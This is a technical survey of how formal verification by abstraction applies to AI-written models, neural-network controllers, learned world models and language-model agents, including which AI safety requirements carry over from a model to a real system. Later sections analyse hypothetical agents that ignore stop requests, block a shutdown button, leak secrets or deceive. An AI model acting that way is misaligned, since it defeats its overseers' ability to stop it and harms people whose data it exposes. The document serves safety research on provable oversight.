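In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted that he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Opus wrote models of the code in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from a particular model and its assumptions. If an AI leaves out an error path when it turns the code into a model, the proof still passes. Some readers concluded that verification now takes only a prompt, and critics answered that nobody knew what the proofs verified. Tolmach and Klaus call this backlash "half right". Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, warns that a correct design does not automatically give correct code, and adds that TLA+ cannot express some requirements.

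Tolmach and Klaus reply that the bugs were real and that the missing link between the model and the code is an engineering problem. Engineers can use a mechanical translator, or run the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. For a concurrent design, they can argue that the model represents all the relevant behaviour of the code. The reply seems right about finding bugs, since an engineer only needs a counterexample that can be reproduced in the code, even if the model is inaccurate. But a claim that the code has no bugs requires the relation between the model and the code.

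Formal models written by AI often fail to match the code. In work on SysMoBench, a benchmark for such models, Claude was asked for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in etcd, a widely used distributed database. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the result was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Specifications by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on conformance to the code.

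The theorem can also be wrong. One AI system was given the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 if 3ˣ = 5 (the correct value is 45) and wrote a formal version in which x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version was provable even though the original claim is false.

Translating between formal languages raises the same problem. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) discusses a project in which AI agents translate TLA+ models into Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and prove the models' properties there. It objects that nothing shows that the translation means the same as the original, and that no proof connects either version to running code.

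### The Raft models of November 2026

The most thorough attempt to combine proof with trace validation comes from Antithesis, a company that tests distributed systems. Earlier in 2026, Lim's *finding bugs in raft implementations* reported that Antithesis had found bugs in every Raft implementation it had tested, including one by the software company HashiCorp. The bugs violated state machine safety, which requires all servers to execute the same commands in the same order. The Raft protocol has a proof, but implementers redesign the protocol for speed and add features that the proof doesn't cover.

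Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 derived TLA+ models from the code of HashiCorp Raft and etcd's Raft library. People told it which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team alternated between model checking, trace validation of test runs and attempts at proof, each of which exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. They fixed both until the models' safety properties were provable and every test run matched its model.

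The final proofs establish Raft's main safety properties, including state machine safety and the rule that each term has at most one leader. Antithesis claims this only for the two designs with the fixes applied, and only for the modelled features. For etcd, those features include changes to the set of servers, where etcd's design deliberately departs from the Raft paper. The proofs do not cover the code itself, and Antithesis considers it still out of reach to reason about distributed systems at the level of programming-language semantics. The matching test runs are the evidence that the code follows the designs. All the properties Antithesis lists are safety properties, so they do not guarantee that the servers ever elect a leader.

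Writing a model for proof differs from writing one for trace validation. Earlier AI-written models of the same two libraries designed for trace validation still had no proofs on a public leaderboard on 20 November. The best AI model succeeded on 44.3% of the 70 hardest of that benchmark's 265 proof tasks, according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026).

The checking tools can have bugs too. In *Who checks the model checkers?*, Konnov (2026) describes finding non-trivial bugs in both TLC and Apalache, two model checkers for TLA+. A new tool, FuzzTLA, looks for more by generating TLA+ specifications and comparing the two checkers' verdicts.

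Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* that even a well-validated model can become outdated when programmers change the code. Antithesis found that the etcd project's own TLA+ model for trace validation was out of date. To catch such mismatches, the monitoring company Datadog keeps comparing its production systems with their TLA+ models. Couvrat (2026) reports in *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* that this exposed a subtle bug that conventional testing had missed.

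## Learned components and learned abstractions, 2018 to 2026

A neural network is easy to translate into a formula, because it consists of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions. But the formula may have millions of terms, and a network that reads camera images also depends on surroundings that nobody can translate. Machine learning enters verification in three ways, which give very different assurance:

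- A trained network is part of the concrete system, and a tool computes bounds that the network's outputs cannot leave. The resulting model is an over-approximation, so ACTL* properties that are true of it carry over.
- A learning algorithm proposes the abstract model or the relation, and a solver proves that the relation holds. The same properties carry over as if a person had written the relation.
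- A network learns its own abstract states by minimising a training loss that measures departures from bisimulation. Nobody proves that the relation holds, so no preservation theorem applies.

### Bounds on a network in a control loop

Suppose a cart is x metres from a wall. At each step, a network with a single neuron reads x and outputs u = max(0, x/2), and the cart moves u metres towards the wall. The cart covers half the remaining distance each time, so AG(x > 0) is true.

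A verifier that starts with x between 1 and 2 can calculate that u is between 0.5 and 1. If it then bounds x − u from these two ranges alone, the lowest value is 1 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The lower bound pairs x = 1 with u = 1, which the network outputs only at x = 2. The model therefore has a false step in which the cart hits the wall, and the error grows when the verifier repeats the calculation:

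| Steps | Real range of x | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

The model still simulates the cart, because each range contains all the real values. But AG(x > 0) is false in the model, so the check is inconclusive. One remedy is to split the starting range at 1.5 and treat the halves separately, which raises the lower bound after one step to 0.25. Another is to keep u as an expression in x, so that x − u simplifies to x/2 and the range is exact.

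In 2018, Xiang and Johnson combined bounds on networks with reachability analysis, for networks that read the system's state directly. Cai, Fan and Bak report in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) that networks in a 2023 verification competition generally had only a few dozen neurons. They studied much larger networks that read images, using existential abstraction on a grid of cells. As with the cart, errors arise within a step when the verifier ignores how the output depends on the state. Further errors arise between steps, when it rounds the result up to whole cells.

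In their emergency braking example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and the controller acts 20 times a second. The grid has 100 × 100 cells, each covering 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. When the verifier rounded after every step, it could not prove any cell safe. A car in the slowest row moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but if that takes it across a cell boundary, the model allows it to be anywhere in the next cell. The modelled car can therefore cross a cell at every step and cover 60 metres in five seconds, a distance that would take the real car more than three minutes.

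Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by treating several control steps as one large network. They proved 384 cells safe with two steps at a time and 2,669 with three. Simulations found crashes from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. Running the controller only 10 times a second made the car slightly less safe but reduced the undecided share to 7.4%, because the model rounded less often.

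Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided every cell of the same benchmark, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe run from each of the other 3,464. Much of the gain came from also working backwards from the crash. They bounded the car's states up to an intermediate step, then showed that no crash was reachable from there in the time left. The work took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

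Over 80% of the cells have been decided for a version with colour images that uses a convolutional network to estimate the distance. The benchmark's original network uses attention, which still lacks good bounds. In about 10 GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was much harder to verify but more accurate, with an average error of 17 centimetres compared with 38 for the convolutional network.

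### What stands in for the camera

In these braking studies, the images come from another neural network instead of a camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) introduced this substitution for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Verification requires a definition of the images the controller may receive, and no formula defines the set of all images that look like a runway.

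Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of the same 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation, such as how much of the centreline marking is visible. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

They divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions. They also proved that it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds if it starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees. This liveness property has a deadline, so a finite over-approximation can prove it. Cai and colleagues later tightened the bounds, which reduced the aircraft's final region from 661 cells to 240.

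For these results to carry over to a real aircraft, the generator would have to produce every image the camera can. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. This shows how well the generator covers the training data, but not whether it covers images from other weather or another runway. One could instead prove that the controller also works for every image within some distance of a generated one, but would still have to show that every real image is that close.

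Akinwande and colleagues replaced the unexplained extra numbers with physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions. Their model lets these conditions change at every step, which only adds behaviours. Their generator also reproduces the scene better, scoring 0.82 on unseen colour images compared with 0.49 for the earlier generator, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. But all the images came from a simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the generator to a camera. The ACTL* theorem therefore covers the loop of generator, controller and car, but not a car on the road.

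For simple scenes, geometry can replace the learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the equations of a perspective camera to calculate what a landing aircraft's controller receives. The proof then depends on the camera and the runway matching the equations. Cai and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for complex scenes.

### TaxiNet

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that uses a colour image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. Researchers have analysed it in several ways without needing a formula for the images.

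The earliest of these studies, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time from many starting conditions. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such runs can reveal violations of this limit but cannot establish a relation that covers every run.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts by allowing TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then derives assumptions about them that are sufficient to keep the aircraft safe. The safety proof then applies to any network that meets these assumptions. Proving that TaxiNet meets them for every possible image would again require a description of those images.

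Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network, TaxiNet, with measured error rates. They sorted the network's estimates into five positions and three headings and tested it on 11,108 images. Of the 7,035 images taken with the aircraft heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. In the model, an aircraft heading straight receives these three estimates with probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Adding the controller and the aircraft's movement gives a Markov chain, from which a probabilistic model checker computes the chance of leaving the taxiway.

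This Markov chain is not an over-approximation. TaxiNet never mistook a left turn for a right turn in 2,101 images, so the model gives that error a probability of 0. If the images are independent samples, they justify 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. They could compute these intervals for only four steps within a two-hour limit.

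The chain also assumes that each error is independent of earlier ones, given the aircraft's position and heading. But the same shadow may mislead the network in many successive images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each condition and computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over two periods of 20 steps. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

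| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the pooled data, as the 2023 analysis did. Its result is too pessimistic by a factor of ten for a bright taxiway and much too optimistic for a dark one.

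Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when the order of the lighting conditions is unknown. Take a fixed set of probability distributions over states. Suppose that, under every lighting condition, a period that starts from a distribution in the set has an error probability of at most ε and, given no error, ends with a distribution in the set. Then k periods in any order, starting from a distribution in the set, have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

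### Relations that hold only statistically

Suppose engineers establish with 95% confidence that a relation holds for every state, and their sampling assumptions are correct. If many teams repeated the sampling, at least 95% would obtain a valid relation. The preservation theorem applies in full to each valid relation, so the same 95% confidence covers all the properties the relation preserves, including liveness. This confidence level doesn't mean that 5% of the system's runs may violate those properties.

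The confidence level has to apply to the whole relation at once. If a model has 1,000 transition probabilities, each with its own 95% interval, about 50 intervals will be wrong on average. Raising the confidence for each interval to 99.995% is enough to give 95% confidence that all 1,000 are correct.

A relation that holds for most steps gives less. Suppose that at each time, the probability that the system takes a step the model cannot match is at most δ. The probability that the model matches the first T steps is then at least 1 − Tδ. With δ = 0.001, this is at least 90% for 100 steps, but the bound falls to 0 at 1,000 steps. For an over-approximating model with n states and no fairness constraints, and a system that never gets stuck, the consequences are:

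| True of the model | Relation holds everywhere, with 95% confidence | Relation misses a fraction δ of steps |
|---|---|---|
| AG p, for the first T steps | true of the system, with 95% confidence | true with probability at least 1 − Tδ |
| AG p, for ever | true of the system, with 95% confidence | no useful bound |
| AF p | true of the system, with 95% confidence | true with probability at least 1 − (n − 1)δ |
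| EF p | does not carry over | does not carry over |

Here the liveness property AF p carries over more easily than safety over unlimited time. If AF p is true of such a model with n states, p must hold within n − 1 steps, by the earlier argument about cycles, so it doesn't matter if the relation fails later. "Infinitely often p" has no useful bound, because the relation would have to hold for ever.

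The rate δ must apply to the states the system reaches in use, and a rate measured on training data may not. TaxiNet estimated the position correctly in 84% of images from the centre of the taxiway, but in only 25% from the far left and 36% from the far right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest this is because training mainly used scenarios in which the aircraft followed the centreline. An error that pushes the aircraft away from the centre therefore makes further errors more likely. If no kind of step is more than c times as likely in use as in the data, a rate of δ in the data implies a rate of at most cδ in use. No such c exists if some kind of step occurs in use but never in the data, such as taxiing in snow.

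### Abstractions that a solver checks

Learning doesn't weaken a proof if a solver checks the result for all states. The usual method is a loop:

1. Collect sample steps of the concrete system.
2. Find an abstract model and a relation that fit the samples.
3. Ask a solver for a state that violates the relation's conditions.
4. If it finds one, add that state's step to the samples and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, the relation holds.

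Suppose x starts between 0 and 4 and each step replaces x with x²/4. The abstract states are "low" for x < 2 and "high" for x ≥ 2. The samples are 1 → 0.25, 3 → 2.25 and 3.5 → 3.06, so the learner proposes that low always leads to low and high always leads to high. The solver finds the violation 2.5 → 1.56, and the learner adds a step from high to low. The solver then proves that no other step is missing. AG(low → AG low) holds in the finished model, so it holds in the system. As with a learned ranking function, it doesn't matter how the learner arrived at its proposal.

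Coppola and colleagues describe several methods that learn different parts of the abstraction:

- Neural abstraction trains a network on samples of how fast the state changes. The result is a model that divides the states into regions, each with linear dynamics and a disturbance, and that a solver can verify.
- Neural simulation relations start from a given finite model. One network represents the relation and another the controller, and a limit on how fast the networks and the system can vary extends the check from samples to all states.
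- Bisimulation learning uses solver queries to build finite models that are stuttering bisimilar to systems with discrete states. If the relation also accounts for divergence, all CTL* formulas without X carry over in both directions.

Suppose a condition requires some quantity to be positive, and the limit on variation is that this quantity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance between states. If the quantity is above 0.05 at every sample, and every state is within 0.01 of a sample, then it is positive everywhere. With samples 0.02 apart along each axis, and distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, covering a unit square takes 2,500 samples and covering a six-dimensional unit cube takes about 16 billion.

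Coppola and colleagues' algorithm for approximate bisimulations is also a loop of this kind. If it terminates, the relation holds, but they guarantee termination only in special cases.

### World models trained with a bisimulation loss

A world model is usually a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so that an agent can plan without trying the actions. An encoder turns observations into abstract states, and the rest of the network predicts rewards and the next abstract state. Methods from 2021 onwards trained encoders so that distances between abstract states match bisimulation metrics.

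These methods considered one action at a time. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) uses skills, which are controllers that run for several steps, such as "walk to the next corner". Its relation merges two histories if the same skills are available after both, and each skill gives the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each group of merged histories. The paper proves that the best plan in the merged model is also the best in the original among plans that use these skills. Joining short skills into longer ones never requires more groups and may allow fewer, because the planner no longer needs details that matter only while a skill is running.

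They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. With 20-step skills, the abstract state carried at most about 56 bits of information, and a separate network could recover the robot's position from it with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With 5-step skills, the abstract state carried up to 121 bits, but the R² was only 0.90. The longer skills let the encoder drop details such as joint speeds. On six other navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 60% of the time on average, second to the best of six methods that plan without a world model, which succeeded 71% of the time.

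Huang and colleagues also prove that training gives a bisimulation if it reaches the global optimum of their objective and the networks can represent the true distribution exactly. The theorem does not cover a network that only comes close to the optimum, and nobody checks whether a trained network has reached it.

A low loss shows that predictions are accurate on average over the data. An average error of 0.001 in the predicted probabilities of the next abstract state could mean an error of 0.001 in every state, or an error of 1 in one state in a thousand and none in the rest. In any case, at most 1% of the data can have an error above 0.1. But a planner searches for actions with high predicted rewards, so it tends to choose states where the prediction is too optimistic.

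The preservation results from earlier sections require a guarantee that holds for every state the system can reach, not just on average. ACTL* formulas that are true of the model carry over only if the model can match every step of the system. The bound on probability errors requires every next-state error to be at most ε, and Nixon's bound on reward errors requires any two merged histories to be at most ε apart.

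The loss can also be low because the abstract states leave out too much. If an encoder maps every concrete state to the same abstract state, the model predicts the next abstract state perfectly. Only the prediction of rewards discourages this, and a reward for reaching a goal doesn't distinguish a safe route from one through a forbidden area. Bisimulation for model checking requires merged states to have the same labels, so a training objective for safety would have to include every label the safety requirement mentions.

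With skills, this problem also arises between abstract states. Even an exact bisimulation, as Huang and colleagues define it, describes only where each skill ends and the reward it collects. If a robot passes through a forbidden area partway through a skill and the reward doesn't reflect it, AG ¬forbidden may hold in the model but not for the robot.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) examines how a world model's predictions relate to its hidden states. If a map from one model's states to another's has an error of at most ε at each step, the two models' predictions differ by an amount proportional to ε, provided later predictions are given less weight. The converse fails in general, because two models can make the same predictions even when no approximate map relates their hidden states. It holds for some restricted classes, such as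 the smallest linear models of a given behaviour, if the difference in predictions is small enough. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show that a network's hidden states are related to the states of an engineer's model.

### Finite models of language-model agents

Language-model agents present the same difficulty as cameras, because no formula defines all the messages and web pages they may read. A finite model can let the agent choose any action the surrounding software permits, whatever it has read. If the software blocks outgoing email once the agent has opened a private file, a model with two states, "opened" and "not opened", is enough to prove that the agent never sends email afterwards. The relation between the model and the real system depends on the software blocking every route for sending email, not on how the language model behaves. But the model cannot be used to prove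 that the agent ever finishes a task, because it also allows the agent to do nothing useful forever.

Another way is to sort recorded transcripts into a few states, such as "planning", "using a tool" and "stuck", and count how often each follows another. The resulting Markov chain has the same weaknesses as TaxiNet's error rates. It also merges transcripts that may continue very differently, because a language model's next action can depend on the whole transcript. Nixon's theorem would bound the resulting error if the agent and its surroundings formed a finite system and someone could bound the distance between any two merged transcripts. For large problems, Nixon replaces the exact method with one that needs less computation but has no such guarantee unless someone measures the gap between the two methods.

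## Which AI safety requirements survive abstraction

The two-state email model is enough to prove that an agent never sends email after opening a private file, because that requirement must hold on every run. AI safety proposals contain many other requirements, mostly in English, and no preservation theorem applies to them until someone has written them as formulas.

Whether a safety requirement survives abstraction can depend on how it is formalized. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that, among other things, "can be safely turned off" when someone activates a shutdown mechanism. This could mean that a stop always remains possible, that the operator can force one, or that the agent stops after every activation. If engineers prove on an over-approximation that the agent stops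 after every activation, the real agent does too, but a proof that a stop remains possible may not hold for the real agent.

Language models often get such translations wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers equip an AI system with a quantitative guarantee made up of three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Where feasible, the world model should over-approximate all the relevant effects of the AI and its environment. The table shows which requirements developers can prove on such a model, assuming that the real system never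 gets stuck.

| Requirement | As a formula | Does a proof on the model carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | AG ¬forbidden | Yes |
| Obey a stop request within k steps | AG(request → stopped within k steps) | Yes |
| Eventually stop | AF stopped | Yes, but a finite model seldom makes it true |
| It always remains possible to stop | AG EF stopped | No |
| The operator can force a stop whatever the system does | The operator has a strategy under which every run reaches "stopped" | Not in general; it does under alternating simulation |
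| The chance of harm is at most 1% | P≤0.01(F harm) | Yes, if the model is an MDP that simulates the system |
| Similar inputs get similar treatment | For all runs r and r′, if the inputs are close, so are the outputs | Yes |
| Secrets do not affect outputs (strict version) | For all runs r and r′, if the public inputs are equal, so are the outputs | Yes |
| Secrets do not affect outputs (permissive version) | For all runs r and r′, there is a run with the secrets of r and the public events of r′ | No |

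The first row holds even when nobody knows how the agent chooses its actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a "safety envelope" as the requirement that every state reachable under any policy the agent may generate is safe. A model that lets the agent choose freely, like the email model, covers all those policies. The same paper requires agents to respond eventually to every high-priority request, but engineers can't prove that on such a model.

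### From "can be stopped" to "stops when asked"

AG EF off was true of the three-state model, so the checker gave the engineers no counterexample, although the four-state machine can stay in busy-b forever. Suppose an operator can request a stop whenever the machine is busy, and the engineers instead require "off within k steps of every request". This requirement is false in the model for every k, because the model can stay in busy, and the checker returns a run in which it does. The machine can match that run by staying in busy-b, so the engineers find the fault.

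The new requirement has a loophole, because a system that never lets a request through satisfies it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore asks for more than obedience: the agent must not stop humans from pressing the button. To close the loophole, engineers can establish these claims:

- AG intact: the agent never blocks or damages the button.
- AG(request → stopped within k steps).
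- Whenever the button is intact, the operator can press it, and pressing it produces a request.

The first two are universal, so engineers can prove them on an over-approximation. The last is existential, but it concerns a button and its wiring, which engineers can examine directly. Together, the claims imply AG EF stopped for the real system. In any reachable state the button is intact, so the operator can press it, and every run that follows stops within k steps. The claims also imply that the operator can force a stop, because pressing the button works whatever the agent does.

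Clarke or one of his coauthors says in a footnote that engineers should want the stronger claim anyway. That seems right for stop requests, because an operator who presses the button needs the agent to stop.

But a well-designed system may not satisfy the stronger claim. For example, an aircraft about to land should not switch off its autopilot the moment someone asks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances C, which gives AG((request ∧ C) → stopped within k steps). It also drops an earlier rule that agents must never cause a shutdown request, because it might be good for an agent to encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. C must then be one of the model's labels, so the abstraction can only merge states where C has the same value.

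Engineers still need some existential claims, such as that the agent can finish its task, because an agent that does nothing never takes a forbidden action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. A proof on an over-approximation can't establish that the real agent can finish a task, but one successful run of that agent can. One run can't establish AG EF stopped, because the formula requires that the agent can still reach a stopped state from every reachable state.

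### Requirements that compare runs

It takes at least two loan decisions to violate the requirement that similar applicants get similar rates. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such requirements in general. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each represented by the set of all its runs, so whether a run is acceptable can depend on which other runs the system has.

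Removing runs from a system never makes an ordinary property false, but it can make a hyperproperty false. Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties, which are those that stay true whenever runs are removed. An over-approximation has all the concrete system's runs and possibly more, so these are also the hyperproperties that always carry over from it to the concrete system.

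Any hyperproperty that uses only universal quantifiers over runs is subset-closed, so it carries over from the model to the system. Suppose every two runs of the model satisfy some condition on their labels. Any two runs of the system have the same labels as two runs of the model, so they satisfy the condition too. If the requirement says that for every run there is another related to it in some way, the second run may exist only in the model. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, conclude that such a requirement is guaranteed to carry over only between equivalent systems.

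*A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) extends LTL with quantifiers over several runs, so engineers can write such requirements as formulas. They can check a condition on pairs of runs by self-composition, which means running two copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary property of the combination. Clarkson and Schneider generalised this to every hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most k finite runs. For example, a system that splits a secret into k shares must not output all k of them across its runs. Checking k copies of a system with n states can mean searching nᵏ combined states.

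As with liveness, if such a requirement holds in the model, it holds in the real system, but a coarse model may violate it even when the system meets it. Suppose a lender's program charges 10 − s/20 per cent interest for a credit score s between 0 and 100. Applicants one point apart get rates that differ by 0.05 percentage points, so the program meets a limit of 0.1. A model that groups scores into bands of ten determines the rate only to within half a percentage point. It allows applicants one point apart to get rates that differ by that much, so the check fails. Engineers can avoid this by abstracting the two copies of the program together. If the model of the pair records the difference d between the two scores, it also determines the difference in rates, d/20.

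Requirements on averages over all runs don't carry over from the model to the real system. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a mean response time of at most one second. If the real system lacks some of the model's fast runs, its mean may be higher. A requirement that both groups of applicants get loans equally often may fail for the same reason if it compares shares of all possible runs. A one-second limit on the response time in every run is an ordinary safety property, so it does carry over, and it implies the limit on the mean.

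### Secure models with insecure implementations

Observational determinism is the strict version of the requirement that secrets do not affect outputs. It requires any two runs with the same public inputs to look the same to an outside observer. Generalized noninterference, the permissive version, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second, so observers cannot rule out any of the possible secrets from what they see.

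Clarkson and Schneider show how the permissive version fails under refinement. In their example, a system holds a secret bit h and freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or h. Both outputs are possible whatever h is, so an observer cannot be certain of h. A refinement can keep only the runs in which the system chooses to output h. The original system allowed all of these runs, but the refined system always reveals the secret.

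Security researchers knew of this problem before anyone spoke of hyperproperties. McLean's 1994 paper *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* showed that permissive security properties fall outside the usual division into safety and liveness. Lamport and Schneider credit McLean with observing there that refinement can destroy these properties. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* calls this the refinement paradox and cites Bill Roscoe's remark that it would take sophistry to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely.

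The paradox is especially dangerous with over-approximations. Take a model in which an agent may send any message at any time, whatever secrets it holds. This model satisfies generalized noninterference, but it over-approximates every agent, including one that sends out all the passwords it finds. So the coarser the model, the easier it is to prove generalized noninterference, even though the proof doesn't show that the real agent satisfies it. Observational determinism is false in this model, so engineers who check that property can at least see that they haven't proved the agent secure.

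There are good reasons to want the permissive version. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a scheduler may vary the order of events without using any secret, and that modellers often replace unknown probabilities with free choice. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) gives an example of a system that violates the strict version because it chooses freely between two public events, even though the choice is unrelated to the secret. A language model that samples its words at random also violates the strict version, even if it has never seen the secret.

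Engineers can often keep the strict version by treating the source of randomness as a public input. It then requires that any two runs with the same public inputs and the same random numbers have the same outputs. This implies the permissive version if the system receives all its inputs at the start and accepts every combination of secret and public inputs. For any runs r and r′, the system then also has a run with the secrets of r and the public inputs and random numbers of r′. By the strict version, this run has the same outputs as r′, so it is the third run that the permissive version requires. As with the stop button, engineers prove the universal part on the model and check directly that the real system accepts the inputs.

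An ordinary safety property can also replace the comparison of runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a policy that forbids a system from writing to the network after reading a file, which is essentially the email rule. If reading the file is the only way to learn the secret, the contents cannot affect what the system sends. If this rule holds in an over-approximation, it also holds in the real system, but it forbids harmless messages too.

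Any proof of secrecy covers only the values classified as public in the model. Lamport and Schneider warn that the secret and public values may together determine everything in an abstract system but not in its implementation, which has more variables. For example, the time an agent takes to answer may depend on a secret even if the text of the answer does not.

### What TLA+ can express

Engineers who write requirements in TLA+ avoid many of these errors because the language cannot directly express the requirements that cause them. Wayne explains that every property TLA+ checks must be true of each individual behaviour. TLA+ cannot express that a game is winnable, that phones use no more energy in energy-saving mode than in normal mode (refuting this takes two runs), or that the 95th-percentile response time stays within a limit.

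Users can test whether something is possible by running the checker on the claim that it never happens and looking at any counterexample. If the model is an over-approximation, that counterexample may be spurious.

TLA+ also makes some requirements that carry over hard or impossible to express. It has no built-in way to say that something happens within k steps, because its safety properties describe single states or single steps. Engineers who want the agent to obey a stop request within k steps have to add a variable that counts steps. TLA+ also can't express properties of floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use.

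Lamport and Schneider showed that self-composition lets the existing TLA+ tools verify many hyperproperties, including generalized noninterference. When a property requires that another run exist, the user supplies a refinement mapping that constructs it. Earlier researchers had proved observational determinism for a model of PharOS, a commercial real-time operating system, but had to add a variable to record its execution history. With self-composition, the proof doesn't need that variable. However, verifying generalized noninterference on a model does not guarantee that it holds for the code.

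### When nobody can label a state "harmful"

A deeper objection is that the preservation theorems require labelled states, and nobody knows how to label a state "harmful" or "deceptive". Wayne's example is an app that recognises birds, which you can't prove correct unless you can formalise the human notion of a bird.

This objection differs from mathematical undecidability. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe after someone has hacked it, although the question becomes decidable over a limited number of steps. An engineer can still prove that one particular agent never takes a forbidden action. But nobody can prove that an agent avoids harmful states without being able to say which states count as harmful.

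Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call "harm" a vague predicate with disputed edge cases and note that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. The severity of the problem depends on why the label is missing.

Sometimes the concrete state determines whether there is harm, but an abstract state represents both harmful and harmless concrete states. Engineers can then label an abstract state "possibly harmful" if any concrete state it represents is harmful, as with the unsafe cells in the robot arm's grid. This labeling is sound, but it produces false alarms.

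In other cases the label depends on something outside the current state. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that an algorithm cannot reliably avoid harm unless it reasons about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 10% of patients die with a treatment and 10% die without it. The treatment might make no difference to anyone, or it might kill 10% of patients and save another 10%. To tell these apart, a model has to pair each patient's actual course with the one they would have had without treatment. "Worse off than without treatment" is then a label on the pair, and "no patient is ever worse off" is a universal property. But nobody can observe both courses of one patient, so recorded data cannot directly confirm that the model covers every real pair.

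Similarly, a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker believes it is false, so a label for deception would have to depend on the AI's internal state. Current methods for reading that state are imperfect.

If the concept itself is vague, someone has to choose a precise definition. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) leaves this choice to the user. It requires only that harm be a yes-or-no event, and it derives upper bounds on its probability. These bounds don't cover harms that the user's definition leaves out.

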